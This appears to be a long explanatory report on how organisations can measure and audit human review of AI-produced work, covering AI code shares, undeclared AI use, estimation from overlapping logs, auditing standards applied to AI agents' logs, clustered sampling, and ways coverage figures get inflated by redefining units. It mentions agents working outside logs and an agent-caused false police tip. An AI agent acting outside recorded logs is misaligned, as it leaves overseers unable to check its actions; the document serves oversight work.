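| Anthropic | Over 80% | Line | Code merged to production at Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Sonar, in EconoTimes | 42% | One person's estimate of their own code | 979 people who had used AI at work | 2025 |
| New Relic, in EconoTimes | 51–75%, according to 67% of respondents | One manager's estimate of weekly output | 200 US decision-makers at companies using AI | Published June 2026 |
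| METR | About 4% | Commit | GitHub, counting only Claude Code | February 2026 |
| Bodkin and colleagues | 16.8% | Pull request | AI developers' repositories, counting visible traces of AI | April–June 2026 |
| Bodkin and colleagues | 22.5% | Line | The same pull requests | April–June 2026 |

The shares range from 4% to over 80%, and much of the difference comes from the choice of population. The highest figures are for companies that build AI models and whose engineers have strong reasons to use them. The lowest covers only work labelled as one tool's, on a site that hosts code from around the world. EconoTimes warns that averaging Google's figure with the two surveys would not produce an industry-wide share. Including the public repositories in the average would not produce one either.

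Comparing shares from different dates is also risky because the amount of code is growing quickly. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025, or roughly 19 million a week, but 275 million a week by mid-2026. A 4% share would be about 770,000 commits a week at the 2025 rate and 11 million at the mid-2026 rate.

### What an AI share can tell a reader about review

A company that knows its total lines of code and the share written by AI can calculate the denominator for one version of review coverage. If it merges a million lines in a month and AI wrote 80% of them, the denominator is 800,000 lines. The numerator can't be calculated from the share, because people might have read all of those lines or none.

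It becomes more useful if the company also knows its review coverage for all code, whoever wrote it. Let a be AI's share and c the share of all code that people reviewed, both counted in the same unit. Coverage of the AI-written code is lowest if people reviewed all the human-written code first, and highest if they started with the AI-written code:

lowest possible coverage = (c − (1 − a)) ÷ a, or 0% if this is negative

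highest possible coverage = c ÷ a, or 100% if this is more than 100%

Suppose people reviewed 50% of all lines of code. If AI wrote 30% of the lines, people could have reviewed anywhere from 0% to 100% of AI's lines. If AI wrote 80%, they must have reviewed between 37.5% and 62.5% of AI's lines. So as AI's share rises, a company can use its overall review rate to estimate the review rate for AI's code more precisely, even if it has no record of who wrote each line.

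Google's process may make this calculation trivial. Tabachnyk and colleagues define a "change list", Google's equivalent of a pull request, as a change submitted after code review. If every submitted change has been reviewed, then so has every change that AI wrote, whatever AI's share is. The phrase "approved by engineers" would also apply equally to code that people wrote.

The phrase could also refer to accepting a single suggestion. In the 2025 figures, a suggestion counted only after an engineer accepted it, so every AI-written character had been accepted by definition. Accepted suggestions added 62 characters on average, about a line of code, which a programmer could easily read first. A change list can be far longer. "Approval" could mean accepting a suggestion or approving a change list, and the word doesn't specify what the engineer must do beforehand.

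An AI share also doesn't show how much code there is to review. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose that was 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and that Claude wrote 80% of the 800. There would be 640 AI-written lines per engineer to review each day, compared with 80 if the share were the same but output had stayed at 100 lines.

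Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses several economic models to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If code is growing faster than research output, each finding comes with more lines to check. A team that reviewed a constant number of lines per project would then report a falling share of lines reviewed.

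AI can increase the number of changes as well as their length. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 Google developers who adopted a tool for small AI edits with 18,000 who did not. Adoption was associated with 17.5% more change lists per developer each month. Each change needs a review, but a figure for AI's share of characters would not show the increase.

Anthropic's 26% is even harder to use as a denominator, because a person cannot open and inspect a category of research. If level 4 is the level called "leads", people supervise that work by definition, so the rating is no evidence of how closely they supervise it. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The 26% could be the same whether each employee supervised one of those agents or a hundred.

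## AI use that nobody declares

The housing association's log didn't include the 40 letters the front-desk clerk wrote with a chatbot, so its coverage figure would have left them out under any unit or attribution rule.

Undeclared use is AI use at work that the worker does not report and the employer's records do not show. Here the worker knows about it, had a chance to report it and stayed silent. Two other kinds of AI use go missing for more innocent reasons:

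- **Allowed but unlogged use.** The employer permits a chatbot but never asks who used it or for what. It could fix this by asking, or by logging the tool.
- **Unnoticed use.** An e-mail program suggests a reply, or a search engine writes a summary, and the worker doesn't think of it as AI. Someone would have to list the AI features in the office's software, because workers can't declare what they don't notice.

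### What it does to a coverage figure

If workers declare 1,000 AI outputs and people review 800 of them, coverage is 80%. But if 40% of all AI outputs are undeclared, the 1,000 declared outputs are 60% of a total of about 1,667. If nobody reviews the 667 undeclared outputs, coverage is 800 out of 1,667, or 48%. If half of them are reviewed as ordinary human work, coverage is 1,133 out of 1,667, or 68%.

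In general, where u is the undeclared share of AI outputs:

true coverage = (1 − u) × coverage of declared outputs + u × coverage of undeclared outputs

It is debatable whether ordinary review should count. A manager who reads a clerk's letter to the end before it goes out has done the same thing whether or not she knows that AI drafted it. But she may read it less suspiciously if she thinks the clerk wrote it. She will probably assume that he looked at the tenant's file, and she has less reason to check whether a regulation he cites exists.

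These reviews should count if they meet the stated test, but on a separate line. In the example, people reviewed 48% of AI outputs as AI work and another 20% as ordinary work. The company can only estimate the 20%, because it doesn't know which outputs belong there. It could base the estimate on its review rate for supposedly human work, but workers who hide their AI use may also steer that work away from reviewers.

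### Surveys of concealment

The 40% is an illustration, and surveys don't measure it directly. The largest survey on concealment is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 were working. They asked, "At your work, how often have you…", with items including "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own". They report that 57% of employees had used AI in such ways.

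The 57% includes people who answered "rarely". On the two separate questions, 61% and 55% said they had done it at least rarely, and 42% and 39% at least sometimes. The 57% seems to be a kind of average, because at least 61% must have done one or both. Presenting AI text to a customer as one's own also differs from hiding it from an employer, whose software may have logged it. The survey covered only intentional use, so it left out AI that people used without noticing. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported even though the survey was anonymous.

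Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell software or advice, and news sites reported the results. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) covers one by the consultancy Deloitte, and Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) covers one by the software company PagerDuty. Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* covers a survey by the payroll software company Gusto, and BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* covers one by the work-management software company Slingshot. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes a poll by Use.AI, which provides access to AI models.

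| Survey | People asked | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries | Used AI in non-transparent ways, even if rarely | 57% |
| Deloitte, in Claims Journal | UK workers | Used a tool the employer bans or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| PagerDuty, in Udinmwen | Office workers | Secretly used banned tools | About 66% |
| Gusto, in Tech.co | 1,000 US employees | Used AI at work without telling their manager | 45% |
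| Slingshot, in BetaNews | Employees | Keep their AI use quiet | 45% |
| Use.AI, in The Next Web | 7,200 adults in the US, Europe and Latin America | Would not reveal AI's role in their own work | 46% |

Deloitte's question was broader than PagerDuty's because it included tools that an employer would merely disapprove of, yet Deloitte reported a far smaller share. This may be partly because many UK workers don't work in offices. Even so, the gap is too wide for either figure to safely represent workers in general.

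Workers also have different reasons for not declaring AI use. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* that many people in the Deloitte survey feared managers would conclude AI could do their jobs. Some paid for their own tools, which also keeps the use out of the employer's accounts. But in the Slingshot survey, 57% of the workers aged 45 to 60 who kept quiet about their use saw no need to mention it. Much of their use may belong under "allowed but unlogged".

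A company's own survey can miss concealed AI use because of the answer options it offers. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, workers could say that they knew the AI policy and followed it, but they had no separate option for knowing it and not following it.

### Why a share of people is not a share of work

All of these figures count people, but review coverage is measured as a share of outputs. Suppose 100 employees produce 2,000 AI-assisted documents in a month. If 57 of them each hide their AI use in one document, 57% of people have hidden AI use but only about 3% of the documents are undeclared. If instead ten heavy users produce 1,000 of the documents and hide their AI use in all of them, 10% of people have hidden AI use and 50% of the documents are undeclared. Asking people whether they have ever hidden AI use therefore doesn't show what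 share of documents is undeclared.

It would help to ask each worker about one document, chosen at random from the month's work. The obvious difficulty is that people who hide AI use may also lie about it. Survey researchers have a technique for this called randomized response, which *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) traces to work by Warner in 1965. In a simple version, each worker flips a coin in private. On heads, they say truthfully whether the document had undeclared AI help. On tails, they say "yes" regardless. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the total is still informative:

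share saying "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 240 of 400 workers say "yes", about 20% of documents have undeclared AI use. If another 30% of documents carry a declaration, then 20 out of every 50 AI-assisted documents, or 40%, are undeclared. The coin adds a lot of noise, so with 400 answers the 20% could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the 40% anywhere from 25% to 50%.

### Measuring the under-reporting

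*Underreporting of AI use* (2026), by Ling, Kale and Imas, reports that estimates of AI use within the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. The researchers asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students put their peers' use at about 90%, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. Since the students and their peers belong to the same population, the two averages should be close. If 90% were right, a third of the students who used AI had denied it. When the researchers showed undergraduates the gap and asked them to explain it, most cited shame and fear of seeming incompetent.

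The students may instead have overestimated how many of their peers use AI. The wording of the question could also have raised the figure for peers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas explains that students had to think of "a representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, the typical friend uses it, so nearly all students might correctly say that their friend does, without anyone having lied about their own use. The 30-point gap is therefore better read as an upper estimate of concealment among these students.

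In a list experiment, people report only on themselves. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many apply to them. If the second group's average is higher by 0.24, the sensitive statement applies to about 24% of people. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. The list experiment put cheating with AI at 23.7%, while 9.6% admitted it when asked directly, according to The Cheat Sheet's *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*. The two methods gave almost the same result for intentions to cheat in future. The data are from May 2023, and cheating carries heavier penalties than most AI use at work, so the ratio of estimated to admitted use may not be the same for employees.

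### Declared use compared with detected text

Researchers can also compare what authors declare with what detectors find. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. About one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using AI disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles for AI use, and in a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any.

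Detectors find undeclared AI use, but they also miss some declared use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of the journal *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged only 40% of the papers that declared AI use. Some of the rest may have contained too little AI text to reach its threshold.

The share of papers that declare AI use also depends on whether publishers and conferences ask for declarations. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, concentrated at one publisher, and Elsevier asks authors for a separate statement. Disclosure was far more common at two AI conferences with disclosure policies. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR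 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. However, some statements say that the authors did not use AI, and one identical statement appeared in 95 submissions, so the answers may be routine.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If a company has two incomplete lists of AI use, the overlap between them can help it estimate how much use is missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

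Suppose workers declare 300 uses of AI in a month, the company's network logs show 400, and 200 are on both lists. The logs caught 200 of the 300 declared uses, or two-thirds. If they also caught two-thirds of all uses, then 400 is two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = 300 × 400 ÷ 200 = 600

The two lists contain 500 different uses between them, so the estimate adds 100 that neither list shows.

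This works only if being on one list doesn't make a use more likely to be on the other. In an office, it probably does. Suppose there were really 1,000 uses, half on office computers and half on personal phones:

| Where | Uses | Declared | In the logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 500 | 250 | 400 | 200 |
| Personal phones | 500 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 200 |

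The lists are unchanged and still give an estimate of 600, which is 400 too low. Workers who use the office network are also the ones who declare, so the overlap is large and makes both lists look more complete than they are. The company could make separate estimates for different groups of staff, but no formula can find phone use that never reaches the logs.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied people paid to answer online surveys and found a large overlap on one platform. Of 49 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 19 said they had used AI and 39 had copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. Seventeen were in both groups, which gives an estimate of about 44 users. On another platform, Prolific, the researchers flagged 4 of 50 people in the comparable group, but nobody admitted using AI. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

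Lists that catch different kinds of use cause the opposite error. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 13,713 economics papers. Of these, 992 disclosed AI use, a detector flagged 1,139, and 137 were in both groups. From these counts, the formula would estimate that about 8,250 papers, or 60%, used AI. Fourie doesn't make this estimate, and it is probably too high. About four in five of the disclosures that could be classified mention tasks such as coding or data work, which the detector was unlikely to catch because they leave no trace in a paper's prose. False flags would also inflate the estimate.

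False declarations also inflate the estimate. Some employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them in order to impress their bosses, according to Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*. If 50 of the 300 declarations were false and matched nothing in the logs, excluding them would lower the estimate from 600 to 500. The company also has to match each declaration to a log entry, which is hard when the log shows that someone opened a chatbot but not what they produced with it.

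### Do strict rules push AI use out of sight?

If declaring AI use means waiting two days for a second reader, a worker with a deadline has a reason not to declare it. Most of the evidence is about bans, disclosure rules and stigma, so it applies only indirectly to review duties.

Gillespie and colleagues found that 67% of employees whose organisations ban generative AI admitted conduct such as uploading company information to public AI tools. The share was 56% where a policy guides its use and 33% where there is no policy. An employer may impose a ban after discovering a leak, so these figures don't prove that bans cause the behaviour. But some employees use AI despite a ban, so a ban doesn't justify entering zero in the denominator.

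He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without, so the policies evidently didn't stop AI use. They also can't have led many authors to stop declaring it, because hardly any had declared it before.

Xu and Malkin's experiment shows how a restriction can damage the record. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%. But 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, which did not happen in the other groups, and the researchers suspect that those participants tampered with the tracking software. The remaining data were also worse, with 29% of responses irrelevant or nearly empty.

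Colleagues' reactions can discourage people from admitting AI use even without a rule. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 US office workers judged the same e-mail and thought less of people who admitted using AI. Atlassian sells workplace software, but a study of students had similar findings. Price's *Everyone's Using It, but No One Is Allowed to Talk About It* (2026) reports that "AI shame" often leads students to hide their use and that confusing policies lead to routine non-compliance.

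Approved tools could make declarations less necessary. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. If the employer's tool is good enough to replace the public ones, its logs will capture use that workers might never have reported. An amnesty for workers who declare past use could uncover some of the rest. The conference figures suggest that many people will disclose when asked, but none of these studies tested an amnesty at work.

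A company could use the two lists to test an amnesty. Suppose declarations rise from 300 to 450 after the amnesty, the logs still show 400 uses, and the overlap rises to 300. The estimated total is still 600 (450 × 400 ÷ 300), which suggests that workers are declaring more of their AI use and not just using more AI. Managers can expect reported coverage to fall, though. In the earlier example, a completely successful amnesty would cut it from 80% to 68% or 48%, even if people reviewed as much as before.

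Workers would have less reason to hide AI use if review didn't depend on declaring it. A company could instead choose documents for review at random or by their consequences. Workers then wouldn't save time by staying silent, and some undeclared AI work would still reach a reviewer.

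## What auditing standards require of a population and a sampling unit

A company that publishes a coverage figure usually also keeps the records behind it. Financial auditors face the same situation. They must judge a company's accounts from a sample of records that the company compiled, and their professional standards limit what they may conclude from that sample. The standards were written with invoices in mind, but most of their rules also apply to AI agents.

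### Population and sampling unit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with small changes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a version of ISA 530, the auditing standard on sampling. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) defines a population as "the entire set of data" from which an auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. It defines sampling units as "the individual items constituting a population", such as invoices or customers' balances. Ireland's more recent edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530 (Updated October 2022)*, defines a sampling unit the same way.

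The PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes the population as the "items comprising the account balance or class of transactions of interest". It does not define a sampling unit and refers to "items" throughout.

Auditors choose the sampling unit, and sometimes they choose a unit of money, such as the pound. They pick a pound at random and examine the invoice that contains it, so a £1,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to be picked as a £20 one.

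Under ISA 530, the population is both what the auditor samples from and what the auditor draws conclusions about. With AI work these often differ, because the frame (the log) may leave out part of the population (the work). The standards require auditors to check that the two match. Under AS 2315, the auditor should determine that the population suits the specific objective of the test. Under ISA 530, the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete, and every sampling unit in it must have a chance of selection, which an action missing from the log does not have.

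### Direction of testing

*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on evidence, distinguishes "existence or occurrence", which is whether the things on a list exist or happened, from "completeness", which is whether the list omits any. An auditor has to test the first by working from the list to evidence of what happened, and the second by working from that evidence back to the list.

An auditor who picks debts from a company's accounts and compares each with an invoice may find debts that are invented or too large, but she won't find debts to suppliers that the company left out to look healthier. According to IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023), Audit Evidence* (2023), testing the recorded debts would not be relevant to whether any are missing. She should look instead at payments made after the year ended, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and records of goods that arrived without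 a matching invoice. AS 2315 has a similar example for sales, in which the auditor starts from shipping documents and checks whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. AS 2315 classes it as "nonsampling risk", because an auditor can examine every recorded item and still miss what nobody recorded. Someone who reads an agent's entire log can establish whether people handled the logged actions properly, but not whether the agent did anything else. To find unlogged actions, the reviewer has to start from effects in the world, such as an e-mail that arrived or a payment that left the bank, and trace each one back to the log.

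Tracing an effect back works only if someone recognises that an agent caused it, and nobody at the Philadelphia police had recognised the false tip as an agent's work.

### Checking a claim about an agent's e-mails

Suppose a large landlord uses AI agents to arrange gas safety checks. Each task covers one building with 20 flats, and the agent sends each flat an e-mail with an appointment time. The landlord claims that in May a person approved every e-mail its agents sent to tenants before it went out. An auditor could test this in six steps.

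She starts by pinning down the claim, which is about approval and not reading.

She then chooses one e-mail to one tenant as the unit. If she counted tasks instead, she would need a rule for a building where a clerk approved 19 of the 20 e-mails.

ISA 530 calls for a clear understanding of what counts as a deviation when the auditor designs the test, so she defines an exception before looking at any e-mails. Here, an exception is an e-mail that went out without a person approving that version. This includes an e-mail in which the agent changed the appointment time after a clerk approved the draft. If a clerk cancelled the agent's draft, nothing went out, so the auditor picks a replacement, as she would for a properly cancelled cheque.

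If the approval record is missing and the auditor has no other suitable way to check, she counts an exception. ISA 530 requires this, and AS 2315 says auditors should ordinarily do it. The rule is particularly useful for AI logs, because a company could otherwise improve its score by losing records. Such an exception means only that the landlord can't show that a person approved the e-mail, which may still have been correct.

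Next she builds the frame. The agents' main log lists 8,000 e-mails from 400 tasks. She has to ask whether any agent handed work to another, since those actions may be in a different log. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that would make this easier. Their "decision–action lineage" follows information from its source to an action and its effects, with one entry for each handover between agents. ISA 500 warns that some electronic information may not be retrievable after a certain period, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep it. If the landlord deletes its logs after 30 days, an auditor who starts in July will find no logs for May.

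The fifth step is reconciliation, which means comparing the frame with a total from an independent source. The landlord's e-mail provider recorded 8,600 messages to tenants in May, 600 more than the log. Suppose the auditor finds that clerks wrote 400 of the extra messages and a second agent sent the other 200, in ten tasks recorded in a separate log. She adds those 200 to the frame, which now holds 8,200 e-mails from 410 tasks.

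The AI supplier's bill is another useful total. If the landlord paid for far more tokens than its logged tasks could have used, some agent is probably working outside the logs. But the bill can't show how many e-mails that agent sent.

Under AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable independent source and if the auditor obtains it directly. If the landlord passes on the provider's records as an electronic file, the auditor has to test whether the landlord modified them, or test the landlord's controls over receiving and keeping them. Asking the provider directly is simpler if the provider agrees.

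Totals can match even when the log is wrong, because errors can cancel out. If the log listed 50 test e-mails that never went out and omitted 50 real ones, the totals would agree. The auditor therefore picks 60 messages at random from the provider's record and looks for each one in the agents' logs or the clerks' own accounts. AS 2315 gives an example with the same numbers, in which an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If 5% of the messages were missing from the logs, the chance of picking 60 without finding a missing one would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If two or more of the 60 are missing, she may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two is only 3.3% of 60. These checks would not detect a clerk who wrote her own e-mails with an undeclared chatbot.

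Finally, she draws the main sample at random from the 8,200 e-mails, across the whole month. AS 2315 tells auditors to examine individually any items for which sampling isn't justified. She might check every e-mail that threatens a tenant with legal action and sample from the rest. But she can't use the hand-picked e-mails to estimate the exception rate among the others, because AS 1105 says that results from specially selected items "cannot be projected to the entire population". For the same reason, the share of problems among the high-priority transcripts that Anthropic's reviewers receive can't be used to estimate the share among its transcripts in general.

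The size of the population hardly affects the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. Sixty independent items support much the same conclusion about 8 million e-mails as about 8,200, so auditing a large fleet of agents need not take much more reading than auditing a small one.

### Why 1,000 actions can be worth 95

Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the 410 tasks at random, checks all 20 e-mails in each, and finds no exceptions. Sending an e-mail is one action, so she has checked 1,000 actions.

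If the true exception rate is p, the chance of finding no exceptions in n independent actions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ n. With n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 25 of the 8,200 e-mails went out without approval.

But the 1,000 actions aren't independent. A clerk in a hurry probably skips all of a building's e-mails rather than a few scattered ones. After seeing that a clerk approved the first few e-mails in a task, the auditor learns less from checking the rest than from checking e-mails in other tasks. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if the result for one e-mail doesn't help predict the others in its task, and 1 if all the results in a task are always the same.

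Let v be the variance of the result for one e-mail. If the 20 results in a task were independent, the variance of their total would be 20v. Correlation adds ρv for each of the 20 × 19 ways to pair one e-mail with another, so the variance becomes:

20v + (20 × 19 × ρv) = 20v × (1 + 19ρ)

The part in brackets is the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For tasks with m sampled actions each, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5:

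design effect = 1 + (19 × 0.5) = 10.5

effective sample size = 1,000 ÷ 10.5 = about 95

95% upper bound = 3 ÷ 95 = about 3%

The auditor can therefore rule out only exception rates above about 3%, or roughly 260 e-mails instead of 25. AS 2315 doesn't cover clustering, so an auditor who followed its example without this adjustment could overstate her evidence tenfold.

She could do better by spreading the sample over more tasks. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no exceptions in every row.

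| Tasks sampled | Actions checked in each | Total checked | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 95 | About 3% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.75% |

Checking 400 actions from 400 tasks gives a much tighter bound than checking 1,000 from 50, but it could take longer, because a reviewer often has to understand a task before she can judge one of its actions.

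The correlation is also an assumption. A sample without exceptions can't be used to estimate it, because every result is the same. With the 50-task sample, a correlation of 0.1 would give a bound of about 0.9%. A correlation of 1 would make each task count as a single observation and raise the bound to about 6%. An auditor without earlier data should publish the 6% bound, or at least state the correlation she assumed.

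### Current guidance on electronic evidence and AI

In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence but not ISA 530. The board decided to keep the rules general instead of writing them for particular technologies, and is taking comments until 15 December 2026.

*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the proposed changes. Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, whereas now they only have to consider this. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter in a given case. To support their evaluation, they would have to test the company's controls over the information or carry out other procedures.

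Under the draft, information also becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. An agent's log would therefore not yet be evidence when the company hands it over, and neither would an AI-written summary stating that people approved everything. The IAASB's work plan (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to accounting periods beginning at least about 18 months after approval, so they are unlikely to affect audits before 2029.

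In the United States, the AS 1105 rule on files that a company received from someone else is newer than most of the standard. It applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement to help auditors follow it. This recent change is the most directly relevant to agents, because suppliers' bills and providers' records usually reach an auditor as electronic files.

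Other guidance concerns the AI that auditors use. The FRC has published guidance for audit firms on generative and agentic AI tools, the first from any audit regulator, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) explains that the IAASB chose non-binding guides partly because it can update them as the technology changes. There will be four, and the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management* page confirms that they add no new requirements. The first came out on 11 November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*. An auditor checking a client's agent logs today therefore relies mainly on the general rules about evidence.

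### Double entry and legal force

An accountant could object that these rules depend on features that AI logs often lack. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, so a mistake in one usually leaves the books out of balance. The law generally requires companies to keep accounting records, and people who falsify them can be prosecuted. An agent's log often has only one entry per action, in a format that the next software update may change, and the company can often decide what to log and when to delete it. Treating such a log like a ledger could give a coverage figure more authority than it deserves.

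Double entry does not catch every omission, however. If a company never records a purchase, both entries are missing and the books still balance. This is why auditors also check later payments and shipping documents.

Someone else also keeps a record of many of an agent's outside actions. The landlord's e-mail provider has one, and so would a bank or a code-hosting site. Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal more and more with other organisations' agents, and then both sides may have logs, though an auditor may not be able to see the other side's. Internal steps such as file searches usually have no outside record, and a company that runs a model on its own computers gets no supplier's bill for using it.

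Auditors do not assume that financial records are sound. Under ISA 500, a company's internal records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them. For an AI agent's log, an auditor could test whether the software writes entries automatically, whether the agent can alter them and who can delete them. If the controls are weak, she needs better evidence, and under the standard a larger quantity may not make up for poor quality. According to the AUASB, the IAASB wants to remove a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from another standard, ISA 200, although auditors still wouldn't need to consider the authenticity of every document.

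The point about legal force is harder to answer, because no sampling method can replace the threat of prosecution for falsifying a record. A coverage figure therefore deserves less trust than audited accounts, especially if it covers steps that appear only in the company's own log. Companies that want a figure others can check should start with actions that have effects outside the company, because an auditor can compare those with someone else's records.

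### What a coverage statement must disclose

The FRC's web page for ISA 530 has its own short coverage statement. A notice warns that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF with "no human verification" of the result, and refers readers to the original.

The table lists what else a company should disclose if it reports coverage above zero, with the landlord's answers as an example. If the company can't answer an item, it should keep the row and write "unknown".

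| Item | What the landlord would write |
|---|---|
| Claim and period | A person approved every e-mail our agents sent to tenants in May, before it went out |
| Unit | One e-mail to one tenant |
| What counts as AI work | Any e-mail that an agent drafted, even if a clerk edited it |
| What the figure leaves out | The agents' searches and file reads, and any e-mails that clerks wrote with an undeclared chatbot (number unknown) |
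| Frame | Two agent logs, with 8,200 e-mails from 410 tasks |
| Reconciliation | The e-mail provider recorded 8,600 messages, of which clerks wrote 400. We traced 60 back from the provider's record and all 60 matched |
| Test for "inspected" | A clerk who could stop the e-mail approved its final version. This doesn't show that the clerk read it. AI reviews don't count |
| Sample | All 20 e-mails from each of 50 randomly chosen tasks, 1,000 in total |
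| Exceptions | None. A missing approval record would have counted as one |
| Uncertainty | Up to about 3% of e-mails may have lacked approval, assuming a within-task correlation of 0.5, or up to 6% in the worst case |
| Who checked | An outside auditor, who obtained the provider's record directly |

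## How a coverage target can be met by redefining the unit

A company chooses its own definitions, so it can answer every item in a coverage statement honestly and still raise its figure the next year without doing more review. A target, such as a legal minimum or a bonus for reaching 90%, gives it more reason to do so.

The American psychologist Campbell described the general problem in a 1970s paper that was later reprinted in a journal (Campbell, 2011). He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart similarly argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control.

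One of Campbell's examples, the police clearance rate, is a fraction much like review coverage. It is the share of crimes that police solve, and officials used it to judge some American police departments. Police could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Suppose residents report 100 burglaries and police solve 20, a rate of 20%. If officers leave 50 of the unsolved burglaries out of the records, the rate becomes 40%. In another example, the unit used for targets changed what Soviet nail factories produced. They made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when planners set them by number. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

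Review coverage can likewise rise because people review more, or because the company changes the unit, the population or the test for "inspected".

### Four ways to raise coverage without reading more

Suppose an AI program writes 100 documents of ten pages each in a month, and people read 10 of them. Coverage is 10%.

Bundling makes the unit larger. The office regroups the documents into 10 batches of 10 and counts a batch as reviewed if someone read any document in it. If each batch contains one read document, coverage is 100%. Even if people had picked their 10 documents at random, expected coverage would be about 67%. Bundling works only with an any-part rule, since no batch would count as reviewed if people had to read all of it.

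An office can raise its coverage by splitting only the documents that people review. Suppose people read 10 of its 100 documents, each ten pages long. If the office counts each page of those 10 as a unit but leaves the other 90 documents whole, it has reviewed 100 units out of 190, or 53%. If it split every document, it would have reviewed 100 pages out of 1,000, which is still 10%. An office that openly mixed pages and documents would look ridiculous, but programmers can get the same effect with pull requests by breaking the changes that colleagues will review into many small ones and putting everything else into a few large ones.

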